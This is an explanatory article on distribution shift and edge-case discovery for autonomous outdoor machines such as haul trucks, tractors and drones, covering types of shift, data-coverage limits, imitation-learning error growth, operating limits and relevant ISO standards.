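# Distribution Shift and Edge-Case Discovery for Autonomous Machines Outdoors

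## What distribution shift means for machines that work outdoors

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions engineers trained or tuned a system on and those it operates in. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, where a distribution describes how often each kind of data occurs. It matters a good deal for autonomous machines that work outdoors, such as haul trucks in open-pit mines, tractors that follow crop rows, forestry robots, planetary rovers, and drones that inspect, spray or deliver. Developers collect data in particular places and months, with particular cameras, but the machines then work in other places and at other times of year.

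Roboticists call most of these workplaces "unstructured". A forest track or a pit floor has very little of the structure that people add to public roads for drivers, such as painted lanes, kerbs and signs of standard shape. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (Choi and An, 2026) contrasts the crisp object boundaries of city scenes with off-road scenes, where similar-looking types of terrain merge through thick, uncertain transition zones. Where grass thins into gravel over several metres, two people labelling the same photograph may well draw the border in different places. *How to Relieve Distribution Shifts in Semantic Segmentation for Off-road Environments* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural objects also have no fixed shape and vary with place and time. The ground changes too. Rain softens it, frost hardens it, and the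 work itself alters it. Loaded trucks press ruts into a haul road, and a tractor halfway through ploughing a field drives beside soil it has just turned over.

### From sensor data to a driving decision

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. On an off-road vehicle, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) supply the raw data. A neural network then turns the data into something a planner can use, often by semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. Hwang and colleagues use eight labels based on drivability: background, smooth, rough, bumpy, soft vegetation, hard vegetation, puddle and obstacle. Planning software assigns a penalty to each patch of ground and searches for a path to the goal with a low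 total penalty. Controllers follow that path by setting the steering, throttle and brakes.

Developers train the network to tell a puddle from smooth soil with hand-labelled photographs rather than written rules. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) notes that the limits within which such a network works are hard to identify, because no specification sets them, and that the network can give a wrong output with high confidence. It adds that traditional safety checks often assume that the output of perception is correct. So if the network labels a waterlogged hollow "smooth", the planner finds a path across it, the controllers follow the path accurately, and the machine drives into a bog even though every other component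 is working correctly.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write $x$ for an input, such as a patch of a camera image, and $y$ for the correct answer, such as "firm ground". The training data are a sample from a joint distribution, which one can split in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y\mid x)\,p(x) = p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The joint distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$ can be factored in two ways. In $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, the first factor is how often each sort of image appears, and the second is the probability of each label given the image. In $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, the first factor is how common each label is, and the second is how things with that label tend to look. Standard training assumes that the joint distribution will be the same in use as in training. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

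In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ does not. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a drone whose developers trained its vision on daytime images and who then fly it at night. An orchard tractor with summer training data is in the same position under a low November sun: long shadows cross the rows, but a trunk is still a trunk. Since the correct answers stay put, the effect on accuracy is easy to write down. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the network is wrong on input $x$. Its overall error rate is

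$$\int e(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

and covariate shift alters only the weights $p(x)$. Suppose a network errs on 2% of evenly lit images and on 20% of images with low sun. If one image in ten has low sun, the error rate is 3.8%. If half of them do, it is 11%. A move to a permanently overcast site would bring it down to 2%, and that too is covariate shift. The damage depends on whether the new conditions put more weight on inputs that the network handles badly.

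In label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x\mid y)$ does not. Sinha and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians. For an off-road case, take a vehicle whose developers trained it where ditches are rare, and send it to drained farmland where every field has one. The ditches look the same as before, yet the right reading of an ambiguous image is different. Suppose a dark strip appears in 80% of the image patches that contain a ditch and in 5% of those that do not. Where one patch in a hundred contains a ditch, a dark strip is a ditch about 14% of the time. Where one in ten does, the figure is 64%. A network tuned to the old site will tend to label the strip as shadow. (Strictly, $p(y\mid x)$ has moved as well, by Bayes' rule, but only because $p(y)$ did.)

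Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$. In Hodge and colleagues' strict definition, $p(x)$ stays the same, so the machine receives the same kinds of images as before, but the correct answers for them change. The shift can be gradual. Sinha and colleagues mention a drone whose controller relies on a learned model of how the aircraft responds to commands, which becomes dangerously inaccurate as the actuators age. The shift can also be abrupt, when an important feature missing from the model's inputs changes between training and use.

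Ground after rain is an outdoor case of the abrupt sort. The top of a clay track may dry and look as it did last week while the soil beneath still holds water and will no longer bear a loaded truck. With $z$ for the hidden moisture,

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)$$

The soil mechanics, $p(y\mid x,z)$, are the same in every season. Rain changes $p(z\mid x)$, the probability that a track with a given appearance is wet underneath, and a camera does not measure $z$. This makes the shift the hardest kind to repair. Under covariate shift, labelled images from the new conditions usually supply the missing information. Here, more images only give the network a better average over wet and dry tracks that look identical. The solution has to be another measurement, such as rainfall records or wheel slip, or a rule that keeps heavy vehicles off the track for a few days after rain.

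Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a new class of object, which Ferreira and colleagues call novelty. Under either name, a network with no label for the new class cannot label it correctly. Ferreira and colleagues reserve "semantic shift" for familiar classes with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes for a detector trained in summer. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, use the term mainly for new classes, such as a kangaroo, which urban training data would lack. Ferreira and colleagues also define distributional shift so that the link between inputs and labels stays fixed, which excludes concept shift. Because usage varies so much, the formula is a safer guide than the name to which kind of shift is meant.

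### External and internal shift

Distribution shift can also be classified by where it arises. Hwang and colleagues call it external when the surroundings differ from those in the training data, and internal when travel over rough ground corrupts the sensor data. They name noise and blur from the terrain as examples of internal shift, and they also drove a small robot with debris on its lens. Mud on a camera housing or dust on a lidar window also counts as internal shift. Both kinds of shift reduced accuracy in their tests. One standard network's average overlap with the hand-drawn labels fell from 83% to 56% on artificially corrupted images, and to 40% or less on images from other datasets.

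Internal shift can occur even on ground the machine has covered many times. A loose camera bracket, for example, can cause a haul truck on a familiar road to produce out-of-distribution inputs, meaning sensor data unlike the data used in training. Hodge and colleagues list degrading sensor mounts, which add vibration, among the causes of covariate shift. A release team that checks only whether a site resembles the training sites will miss this kind of shift.

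Distinguishing sensor faults from external shift is useful mainly because the remedies differ. For sensor faults, Ferreira and colleagues suggest retuning the sensor or switching to a backup. Wiping a dirty lens also restores the old distribution. Operators can't reverse an external shift such as a change of season, so they need data from the new conditions or limits on where and when the machine works.

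Some cases are hard to classify as either a change in the surroundings or a sensor fault. Fog is part of the surroundings, but it also adds noise to a lidar scan, as *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving* (2022) notes. Fitting a new model of lidar to the same truck changes the data even though the surroundings are the same and nothing has broken. The paper lists this separately as sensor shift, alongside changes in how objects look and in which objects are present. Ferreira and colleagues class both bad weather and sensor faults as covariate shift, which is reasonable when the corruption is mild. But once mud covers the part of the lens where a boulder would appear, the image no longer contains the information needed to detect it, so $p(y\mid x)$ has changed too.

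### Unusual inputs, edge cases and failures

"Out of distribution", "edge case" and "failure" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Out-of-distribution data is unlike the data in the training set. An edge case is a situation outside what the designers provided for. A failure is an event, such as the machine hitting something, bogging down, or stopping where it had no reason to.

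Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, put the gap between unusual data and wrong answers into symbols. For a network $f$ and the true answer $\Omega(x)$, they define the network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

The inputs that resemble the training data only partly overlap with the inputs a network classifies correctly. In one example, a network sorts small photographs into ten classes. It is right on 93.7% of ordinary test photographs, so it mislabels about one familiar image in sixteen. Doubling the brightness plainly alters the images, yet the network still gets 80.4% of them right. Accuracy falls to 55.2% at three times the brightness and 37.9% at four times, with no point on that scale that marks where "out of distribution" begins.

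A distribution shift can be harmless to an off-road machine. *Analysis of LiDAR Configurations on Off-road Semantic Segmentation Performance* (2023) trained a network on simulated scans from one lidar configuration and tested it on scans from another. Accuracy fell in most combinations, especially where the terrain also changed, but in some it was higher than when the sensor stayed the same. Because the scans were simulated, the result does not show how often shifts are harmless in the field.

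On Mars, by contrast, ordinary-looking input preceded a serious failure. In April 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a patch of ground that scientists later named Troy, where, according to NASA, its wheels broke through a crusty surface into soft sand underneath. Spirit never got out. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Mars Rover Yielding New Clues While Lodged in Martian Soil* describes wheels dug in more than hub deep and at least three layers of soil beneath a blanket of darker sand. In an image of the area, NASA calls the site "inconspicuous". Spirit predates learned terrain labelling, so the episode is evidence about ground and cameras, not neural networks, but a network working from the same images would have faced the same difficulty. The episode also may not count as a shift at all. If crusts that looked like this had always hidden soft sand now and then, $p(y\mid x)$ had not changed,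 and Spirit drove onto one of the crusts that did.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), writing about self-driving cars, define an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention before a system can handle it safely. They define a corner case as a rare combination of normal operating conditions, such as an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. A corner case is also an edge case only if the system needs special design work to handle it. Something a person would hardly notice can be an edge case too, and they give the example of a light haze that makes perception fail. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in a vocabulary from the British standards body, instead defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value of one parameter, and a corner case as a combination of such values. The definition by Koopman, Kane and Black is more useful outdoors, where trouble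 often comes from a combination of ordinary conditions, such as dust and a low sun behind a parked vehicle. Its drawback is that nobody can tell whether a scene is an edge case without knowing the system.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman later broadened the term "edge case" to include anything under-represented in the training data, however often a machine may encounter it in the world. One of his examples is a damp road after rain, which lies between a cluster of "dry" data and a cluster of "wet" data, so a learned system may treat it arbitrarily as either.

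A wrong label does not always cause a failure, and some wrong labels are more dangerous than others. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) shows a horse on a road, an object the network was not trained to recognize. If the network labels the horse as a vehicle and the planner stops, the label is wrong but causes no harm. Hwang and colleagues observe that labelling impassable ground as passable raises the risk of a collision, while the reverse mistake makes the path less efficient. This is why Sinha and colleagues want engineers to judge the competence of the whole robot and not just the accuracy of its perception.

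"Unusual" also has to be defined relative to something, either the operational design domain (the stated conditions in which a machine is meant to work without a human driver) or the part of that domain that the training data cover. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a European traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but may be missing from the training data. Similarly, if a mine permits driverless haulage in rain but its trucks' training logs come from dry months, a wet day is within the trucks' operating limits but not covered by their training data.

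## Why training data cannot cover the conditions in the field

If a mine's trucks were trained only on logs from dry months, the mine can close that gap by recording in the rain. Other gaps remain however long the recording continues, and there are four arguments for why: conditions combine in too many ways, many types of condition are rare, a machine's own mistakes take it to places missing from its training data, and conditions change over time. The arguments differ a good deal in strength, and the first is the weakest, although it gives the most striking number.

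### Combinations of conditions

Take twelve factors that affect an off-road machine: soil type, soil moisture, slope, roughness, vegetation, sun angle, rain or snow, airborne dust, temperature, payload, speed and the state of the camera lens. Divide each into five levels. The number of combinations is

$$5^{12} = 244{,}140{,}625$$

and a minute of driving in each would take some 465 years without a break.

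That total depends heavily on using five levels per factor. With three levels per factor, there are 531,441 combinations, and collecting a minute of data for each would take about a year. Some combinations, such as frozen ground in a heatwave, never occur.

A model that generalises does not need an example of every combination. With twelve factors at five levels each, if the effects of the factors added up, the model would have to learn one baseline and four adjustments per factor, or 49 numbers in all. Allowing every two factors to interact raises this to 1,105, and every three to 15,185. Testers rely on the same idea when they use covering arrays, which are small sets of tests in which every pair or triple of levels occurs at least once.

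For artificial data, researchers can calculate how many fewer training examples a deep network needs when it learns parts of inputs instead of whole inputs. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) uses data generated from a grammar. A label expands into a short group of hidden symbols, each of which expands into another group, and so on until the last level produces a visible row of symbols. The network has to recover the label from that row. With $v$ symbols per level, $m$ equally likely expansion rules per symbol and $L$ levels, it needs on the order of $vm^L$ examples. For 25 symbols, 25 rules, two levels and groups of two, that is 15,625 examples, compared with 390,625 possible inputs. Adding a third level raises the number of possible inputs to about 153 billion, but the network needs only 390,625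 examples.

Outdoor scenes have no grammar that specifies how conditions combine, and training data can safely leave out a combination only where its effect follows from the effects of its parts. For some combinations it does not follow. Dust alone dims the outline of a parked vehicle, and a low sun alone puts glare in part of the image, but sunlight scattering off dust can white out the whole frame. A network trained on each condition separately may have learned nothing useful about the two together.

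The parts themselves can also be rare. In the artificial data, the number of examples needed to learn a rule is inversely proportional to the rule's frequency, so a rule that applies one time in 10,000 takes 100 times as many examples to learn as one that applies one time in 100.

### Rare types of condition

Suppose that the conditions a machine meets fall into $K$ types, and let $p_k$ be the share of encounters that are of type $k$. After $n$ independent encounters, type $k$ has still not come up with probability $(1-p_k)^n$. The expected unseen mass, meaning the probability that the next encounter is of a type not yet observed, is therefore

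$$U(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,(1-p_k)^n$$

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived the same sum for the error rate of a program that memorises every example and fails on anything new. Statisticians use an equivalent model to estimate the chance that the next animal seen will belong to a species not yet in a log of sightings.

The chance that the next encounter is of a new type, called the unseen mass, depends on how unequal the frequencies of the types are. In many kinds of data, a few types are very common and many others are rare. Statisticians call this pattern Zipf's law when frequency falls as a power of rank. If there are 10,000 types with frequency proportional to 1/rank, the most common makes up about 10% of encounters and the rarest appears about once in 98,000. The unseen mass is then about 41% after 1,000 encounters, 18% after 10,000 and 2% after 100,000.

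Other assumptions about the tail give very different answers:

| Assumed types and frequencies | After 1,000 encounters | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 types, all equally frequent | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 types, frequency ∝ 1/rank | 41% | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 types, frequency ∝ 1/rank | 63% | 47% | 31% |
| 10,000 types, frequency ∝ 1/rank² | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

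If all K types are equally frequent, the unseen mass after n samples is close to $e^{-n/K}$, which starts high and then falls quickly. If frequency is proportional to 1/rank, each tenfold increase in data reduces the unseen mass by a roughly constant number of percentage points (about 23 for 10,000 types) until nearly all types have been seen, so the result depends heavily on the number of types. In this case the number of types must be finite, because the sum of 1/rank grows without limit and the shares of an infinite list could not add up to 100%.

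Steeper tails do allow an unlimited list. For frequencies proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ with $\alpha>0$, Hutter found that the error falls as

$$U(n) \propto n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

For 1/rank² ($\alpha=1$) this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so cutting the unseen mass to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. He also showed that the remaining errors come mostly from types with a frequency near $1/n$. After 10,000 encounters, the typical surprise is something that happens about once in 10,000, and by the time the team has collected examples of it, the typical surprise is something rarer.

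According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), research on how people learn debugging, assembly and repair independently arrived at the same formula for the exponent. The exponent can also appear when a learner does more than memorise. When Cagnetta and colleagues gave the rules at one level of their grammar Zipf frequencies, the networks' classification error eventually fell at Hutter's rate, after an early phase whose length depended on the hierarchy. When the network instead predicted the next symbol in a sequence, the rule frequencies did not change the long-run slope. Learning the structure of the data can thus remove the effect of rare parts on the slope in some tasks, but it did not do so in classification, which more closely resembles labelling terrain.

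The calculation could err in either direction, because a network may handle a type it has never seen, such as a new shade of gravel, or may need more than one example of a type before it gets it right. The value of $K$ also depends on how types are defined. The formula assumes independent encounters, but encounters during a recording drive are not independent. A camera running at ten frames a second collects about six million images in a week, but if the week was dry and the truck stayed on one road, those images may hold no more variety than a few dozen separate visits would. The 18% is therefore only an illustration and is unsuitable for a safety case. The slow decline is better supported than any single percentage, provided the tail is long.

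### A machine that changes its own inputs

Rare conditions are a problem for fixed cameras too, but a moving machine has an additional difficulty because its actions affect what its sensors receive next. This effect is easiest to analyse in imitation learning, where engineers train a controller to copy the actions of a human operator or another expert, so the training data come from places the expert went. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error from imperfect copying can grow with the square of the length of the task.

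Let $T$ be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the controller's average error rate in the situations that the expert visits. Write $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's expected total cost and $J(\hat\pi)$ for the controller's. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result,

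$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

At ten decisions a second, 100 seconds of driving takes 1,000 steps. With an error rate of 0.0001, mistakes would add an expected $T\epsilon = 0.1$ bad steps if each affected only the step where it occurred. The bound allows up to 100. A controller could reach that limit because $\epsilon$ is an average over the run, so all the error could occur at the first step. The controller would then go wrong at the start with probability 0.1, and if it never recovered, all 1,000 steps would be bad. If the chance of a mistake were the same at every step and recovery were still impossible, the expected number of bad steps would be about 48.

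*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov et al., 2012) describes a small quadrotor trained to steer between trees by copying a pilot. The pilot turned away from trees early, so most of the training images showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was less accurate and sometimes ended up heading straight for a trunk, closer than the pilot had ever been. The demonstrations contained no hard turns from that position, and more flights by the same careful pilot would have added more images of trees off to the side rather than the missing turns.

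DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), proposed by Ross and colleagues, collects the missing examples by letting the learner make mistakes. Engineers first train a controller on an expert's demonstrations. The controller then takes over, while the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it gets into. Engineers add these examples to the earlier data, retrain on everything, and repeat. In the forest, the pilot moved a joystick as the drone flew, and the software recorded his commands without carrying them out.

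The added labels can replace the $T^2$ with a term that grows in proportion to $T$. The guarantee is roughly

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N$$

plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that one controller could achieve over all the situations collected, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an operator can put things right within about five steps, $u$ is about 5, and the 100 in the example becomes 0.5. That assumes the error rate is still 0.0001 on the wider and harder set of situations, which it may not be. And $u$ depends on the ground. On a flat stubble field a tractor can steer back from almost anything. Beside a ditch, one wrong action may be beyond correction, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

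After three rounds of the method in a park, the drone flew about 50 m on average before a failure. A newer drone averaged about 40 m in dense forest, with a tree about every 3 m in each direction. Both averages rise to about 120 m if failures caused by the camera's narrow view or by branches and leaves are excluded. In the park, hard-to-see obstacles such as branches accounted for 31.7% of failures and the narrow view for 29.3%. Better labels could not have prevented the narrow-view failures, because the trees were outside the frame.

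Collecting the labels was also awkward because the drone did not respond to the pilot's joystick. Without that feedback, he tended to turn too hard, and the controller could have learned to do the same. The researchers added a line on the screen showing where each command would lead and let him label recordings at a third of normal speed. He also took over before likely crashes, so the data left out the most dangerous moments.

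In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) used a planning program instead of a human expert to teach a car to drive on dirt tracks. Humans label this kind of driving badly frame by frame, because a driver at speed on loose dirt reacts to how the car feels, and a single image does not contain that information. The program relied on over $6,000 of positioning and motion sensors, while the one-fifth-scale car it taught carried less than $500 of sensors. Controllers trained while the learner drove generalised better than controllers trained on fixed demonstrations. To use this method for a haul truck, somebody would first have to build an expert program that handles the ground reliably, and they might then need the learner only to save money on sensors.

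Error can grow even faster than the $T^2$ bound, which assumes that the learner rarely makes a mistake. A learner that imitates continuous actions, such as steering angles, is almost always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed worst-case tasks in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances to the machine die out quickly by themselves. They also showed that plain copying works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Action chunking, which means carrying out several predicted actions before observing again, helped in their simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies. However, Simchowitz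 and colleagues proved that if the machine may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in every case.

A release team can easily miss all of this because the usual test measures error on a held-out part of the expert's data. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how far that error can diverge from performance once the learner is in control. The bounds do not apply directly to a machine that uses learning only to label terrain and leaves the driving to a planner, but the same mechanism can still operate there. One wrong label may send a truck wide on a bend, where its camera views the edge of the road from an angle that no training drive included.

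### Season, site and wear

The mix of conditions outdoors changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why data differ between training and use: a biased choice of training examples, a changing environment, a change in how the data are measured, and new classes of object. All four occur outdoors. Even discarding blurred frames before labelling can bias the training sample towards clean lenses.

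A second year of recording helps with the seasons because they repeat. It helps less with a pit that gets deeper every month, or a part that is more worn than it has ever been. In these cases the training data are out of date as well as incomplete, and the earlier formula for $U(n)$ no longer holds because it assumes fixed frequencies.

How badly can a classifier do after such a change? Ben-David and colleagues gave the standard theoretical answer in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Consider classifiers with two labels, such as "drivable" and "not drivable". Let $R_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{new}}(h)$ be the error rates of classifier $h$ in the training conditions and in the new ones. Their bound is

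$$R_{\text{new}}(h) \le R_{\text{old}}(h) + d + \lambda$$

The distance $d$ compares two sets of images without using their labels. It is the largest change, from old conditions to new, in how often any two classifiers of the chosen kind disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of error rates under old and new conditions that any single classifier of that kind can achieve.

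The proof uses the best joint classifier, $h^*$. In the new conditions, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $d$ higher than in the old conditions, where it was at most the sum of their two error rates. Adding these up gives the bound. With a training error of 2%, a distance of 0.15 and a best joint error of 3%, the error in the new conditions is at most 20%.

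That is an upper bound, and the true figure might well be 2%. The bound may also be useless, because a flexible family of networks is likely to contain two that agree on nearly all summer images and disagree on nearly all winter ones. In that case, $d$ is close to 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

A low distance is reassuring only if $\lambda$ is also low, and nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without labels from the new conditions. The clay track that looks dry while the soil beneath is wet shows why this matters. If such tracks make up 40% of the images in both seasons, look identical in both, and are firm in summer and soft in winter, then $d$ is zero. But any classifier that is right about them in summer is wrong in winter, so $\lambda$ is at least 40%. A team that compared only the unlabelled images would find no shift. Methods that adapt a network by making old and new images look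 alike to it can lower $d$ but raise $\lambda$, for instance if the network comes to treat a snow-filled ditch like a pale summer track.

The bound also concerns average error, so a 2% error rate counts the same whether the errors fall on harmless gravel or on boulders. It applies only to one stated set of new conditions and requires data from them, so a team can't use it for next year's site if nobody has collected data there yet.

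### Larger fleets and pre-trained models

A sceptic could accept the mathematics but doubt that it will matter for much longer, because the arguments assume a network trained from scratch on one team's recordings. Developers can now start from a large model pre-trained on huge image collections that already include mud, fog, snow and many animals. A fleet of hundreds of machines can also cover in a week what one test vehicle covers in years. In the 1/rank example with 10,000 types, increasing the number of encounters from 10,000 to 100,000 cuts the unseen mass from 18% to 2%, and a million encounters reduce it to almost zero. Pre-training should also help a network generalise across combinations, which was already the weak point of the first argument.

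Much of this is right. The argument from the number of combinations is weak against a good pre-trained model, and the argument from rare types is weaker wherever there are few types, though the size of the gain for a particular off-road machine has to be tested. Simulation can add further data. Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, describes how developers vary simulated conditions widely in the hope that the real ones fall within the range. He also cautions that no simulator models the world perfectly, so robots trained in one tend to do worse outside it.

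A larger fleet also encounters more new situations in total. Under the 1/rank² tail, if a fleet is ten times as large and shares all its data, its unseen mass (the probability that the next encounter is of a new kind) is about 3.2 times lower after the same period. But the fleet has ten times as many encounters a day, so it meets about 3.2 times as many new situations daily. Each machine is safer, but the operator may record more incidents. If all the trucks work in one pit through one dry season, the gain is smaller than the fleet's size suggests, because their encounters are far from independent.

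General image collections contain little data specific to one machine, such as how its controls respond when a part wears or what its camera records through a smear of hydraulic oil. They also contain few examples of how a controller should recover from its own errors. A fleet can collect these examples, but only by letting machines get into trouble, or close to it, with someone ready to supply the right action.

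Neither a larger fleet nor a pre-trained model helps predict whether the clay track will bear a truck, because that depends on moisture, which does not show in any images.

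## Setting operating limits and listing hazards before testing

A machine's operational design domain is the set of its operating limits, such as a rule that keeps heavy trucks off a clay track after rain. A release team should write these limits before it tests anything, because they determine which conditions the tests must cover. The team should also list the ways the machine could cause harm while working within them.

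### Limits that somebody can measure

A truck that cannot sense friction cannot follow a rule against driving on slippery roads. *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, gives the example of a rocky surface whose grip changes over a day. A machine cannot easily perceive that change, though an experienced driver would expect it.

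For every limit, the team should therefore name who or what measures the condition. The values in this table are only examples, and a real site would have to set its own.

| Condition | A limit that someone can check | Who or what measures it | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Only roads that a crew has surveyed in the past week | Survey crew; the machine's position receiver | A rockfall or washout since the survey |
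| Slope | At most 10% along the road and 4% across it | Site map; tilt sensor on the machine | A soft edge that gives way under load |
| Surface state | No descent after rain or watering until a test vehicle has braked at 2 m/s² on the ramp | A driver with an accelerometer | Wet patches beside the tested line; differences between the two vehicles' tyres |
| Vegetation | Nothing taller than 30 cm in the machine's path | Lidar; weekly inspection | A stump or ditch under shorter grass |
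| Dust | Lidar detects a marker board 80 m ahead | Lidar, with boards at known positions | Dust between the boards |
| Precipitation | Less than 5 mm of rain in the past hour | Rain gauge | A shower at the other end of the site; water already in the soil |
| Light | No travel towards a sun lower than 10° | Clock, map and heading | Glare from wet ground or lamps |
| People and animals | Nobody on foot in the zone; a radio tag on every manned vehicle | Gates and tag readers | Animals; anyone who enters without a tag |
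| Communications | Stop after two seconds without a message from the control room | Timer on the machine | Dead spots further along the route |

The last column lists what the tests and the hazard analysis still have to address. The interval between measurements determines how long a problem can go undetected. A timer on the machine detects a lost connection within seconds, but a branch that falls between weekly inspections can go undetected for six days.

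If each condition has its own limit, the limits permit every combination of allowed values, including dangerous ones. Writing a rule for every combination is impractical. Fraunhofer IESE warns that even simple off-road environments would need a vast set of rules, and it considers current methods for describing operating domains not yet advanced enough for off-road scenes. A team can keep the list short by writing joint limits only where one condition is known to make another worse, such as dust with low sun or a slope with a wet surface.

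To reduce the chance of leaving something out, Fraunhofer IESE recommends a six-layer description, which researchers first developed for road vehicles. The layers are the shape and state of the ground, fixed installations such as gates, temporary changes such as a fallen tree, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as maps. In its white paper, Fraunhofer IESE also objects that fixed limits tend to assume the worst case and so keep machines idle or slow when conditions are good. It proposes adjusting the safety settings during work, for example with a probabilistic model that estimates how likely a dangerous situation is. That could recover a good deal of working time, but if nothing on the site measures grip, the adjustable limit will miss changes in grip just as the fixed one does.

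Operating limits also need to be tested. A technical specification for automated motorway driving from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) includes a test in which the vehicle approaches the geographical boundary of its domain and another that checks whether the system refuses to engage outside it. A mine could do the same by sending a truck towards the edge of the surveyed area, or trying to start it in heavier rain than the limit allows. It should also test the truck with the rain gauge disconnected, because if the software treats a missing reading as zero rainfall, it won't enforce the rain limit when the gauge breaks.

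### Known and unknown hazards

Some situations inside the operating limits will still be dangerous. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with dangers that arise although no part has broken. It calls the circumstances that set them off triggering conditions, and sorts scenarios with two questions: does the team know about the scenario, and is it hazardous? Applied to a haul truck, the resulting grid might look like this:

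| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dry ramp at normal speed | A ramp that a water truck has just sprayed |
| **Unknown** | A new colour of gravel that the network happens to label correctly | A combination that nobody has listed and that the truck handles badly |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous parts until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazards, they change the design or tighten the operating limits, then test whether the change worked. They must first find unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and driving. Each hazard they find moves to the known part, so a team that searches well will see its list of known hazards grow before it shrinks. A manager who treats a short list as a sign of safety would therefore reward teams for searching less.

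The number of scenarios in each part is a poor measure of risk. A scenario that occurs every shift and could kill someone matters more than fifty that occur once a decade and scratch paint. No one can count the unknown hazards directly, either. The unseen-mass calculation estimates how often something new will turn up, but not how much harm it will do.

Tightening the operating limits removes scenarios from the grid only if someone can enforce the new limits. If a manual excludes wet ramps but trucks keep driving down them because nothing on the site detects that they are wet, wet ramps still belong on the list of hazards.

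### What the standards require

The main standard for haul trucks and other earth-moving machines is ISO 17757. ISO confirmed the current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), in 2024. The requirements described here come from its predecessor, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), which has almost the same stated scope, but anyone certifying a machine needs the 2019 wording. The 2017 edition requires a documented risk assessment and a way to stop every machine from a safe distance. The system must also adapt to environmental conditions as long as they stay "within identified constraints". People or software may do this by lowering speeds, halting work or closing areas.

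ISO's clause on environmental conditions gives no figures for rain, dust or grip. It leaves them to the risk assessment, so a mine whose assessment overlooks wet ramps will have no constraint on them. Under the braking clause, the test starts when the driver presses the pedal on a manned machine, but when the command reaches the brake subsystem on an autonomous one. The autonomous test therefore leaves out the time the machine needs to detect an obstacle and decide to stop, which the team has to measure separately and add.

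Tractors come under ISO 18497, which ISO reissued in four parts in 2024. Part 1, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), sets out design principles but does not cover detailed requirements for design and verification. In the final draft, ISO explains that farm machines and their functions vary too much for one set of risk measures. For the same reason, the committee chose not to use the six levels of automation used for cars. The committee expects further standards for particular types of machine to supply the detail. Part 4 covers principles for verification and validation.

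Part 1 of the agricultural standard excludes forestry and work on public roads, so the standard does not cover forestry robots. The mining standard extends its principles only to other machines on mining and earth-moving sites. The agricultural principles apply only to hazards that a risk assessment has found significant, so they do not cover hazards the assessors missed.

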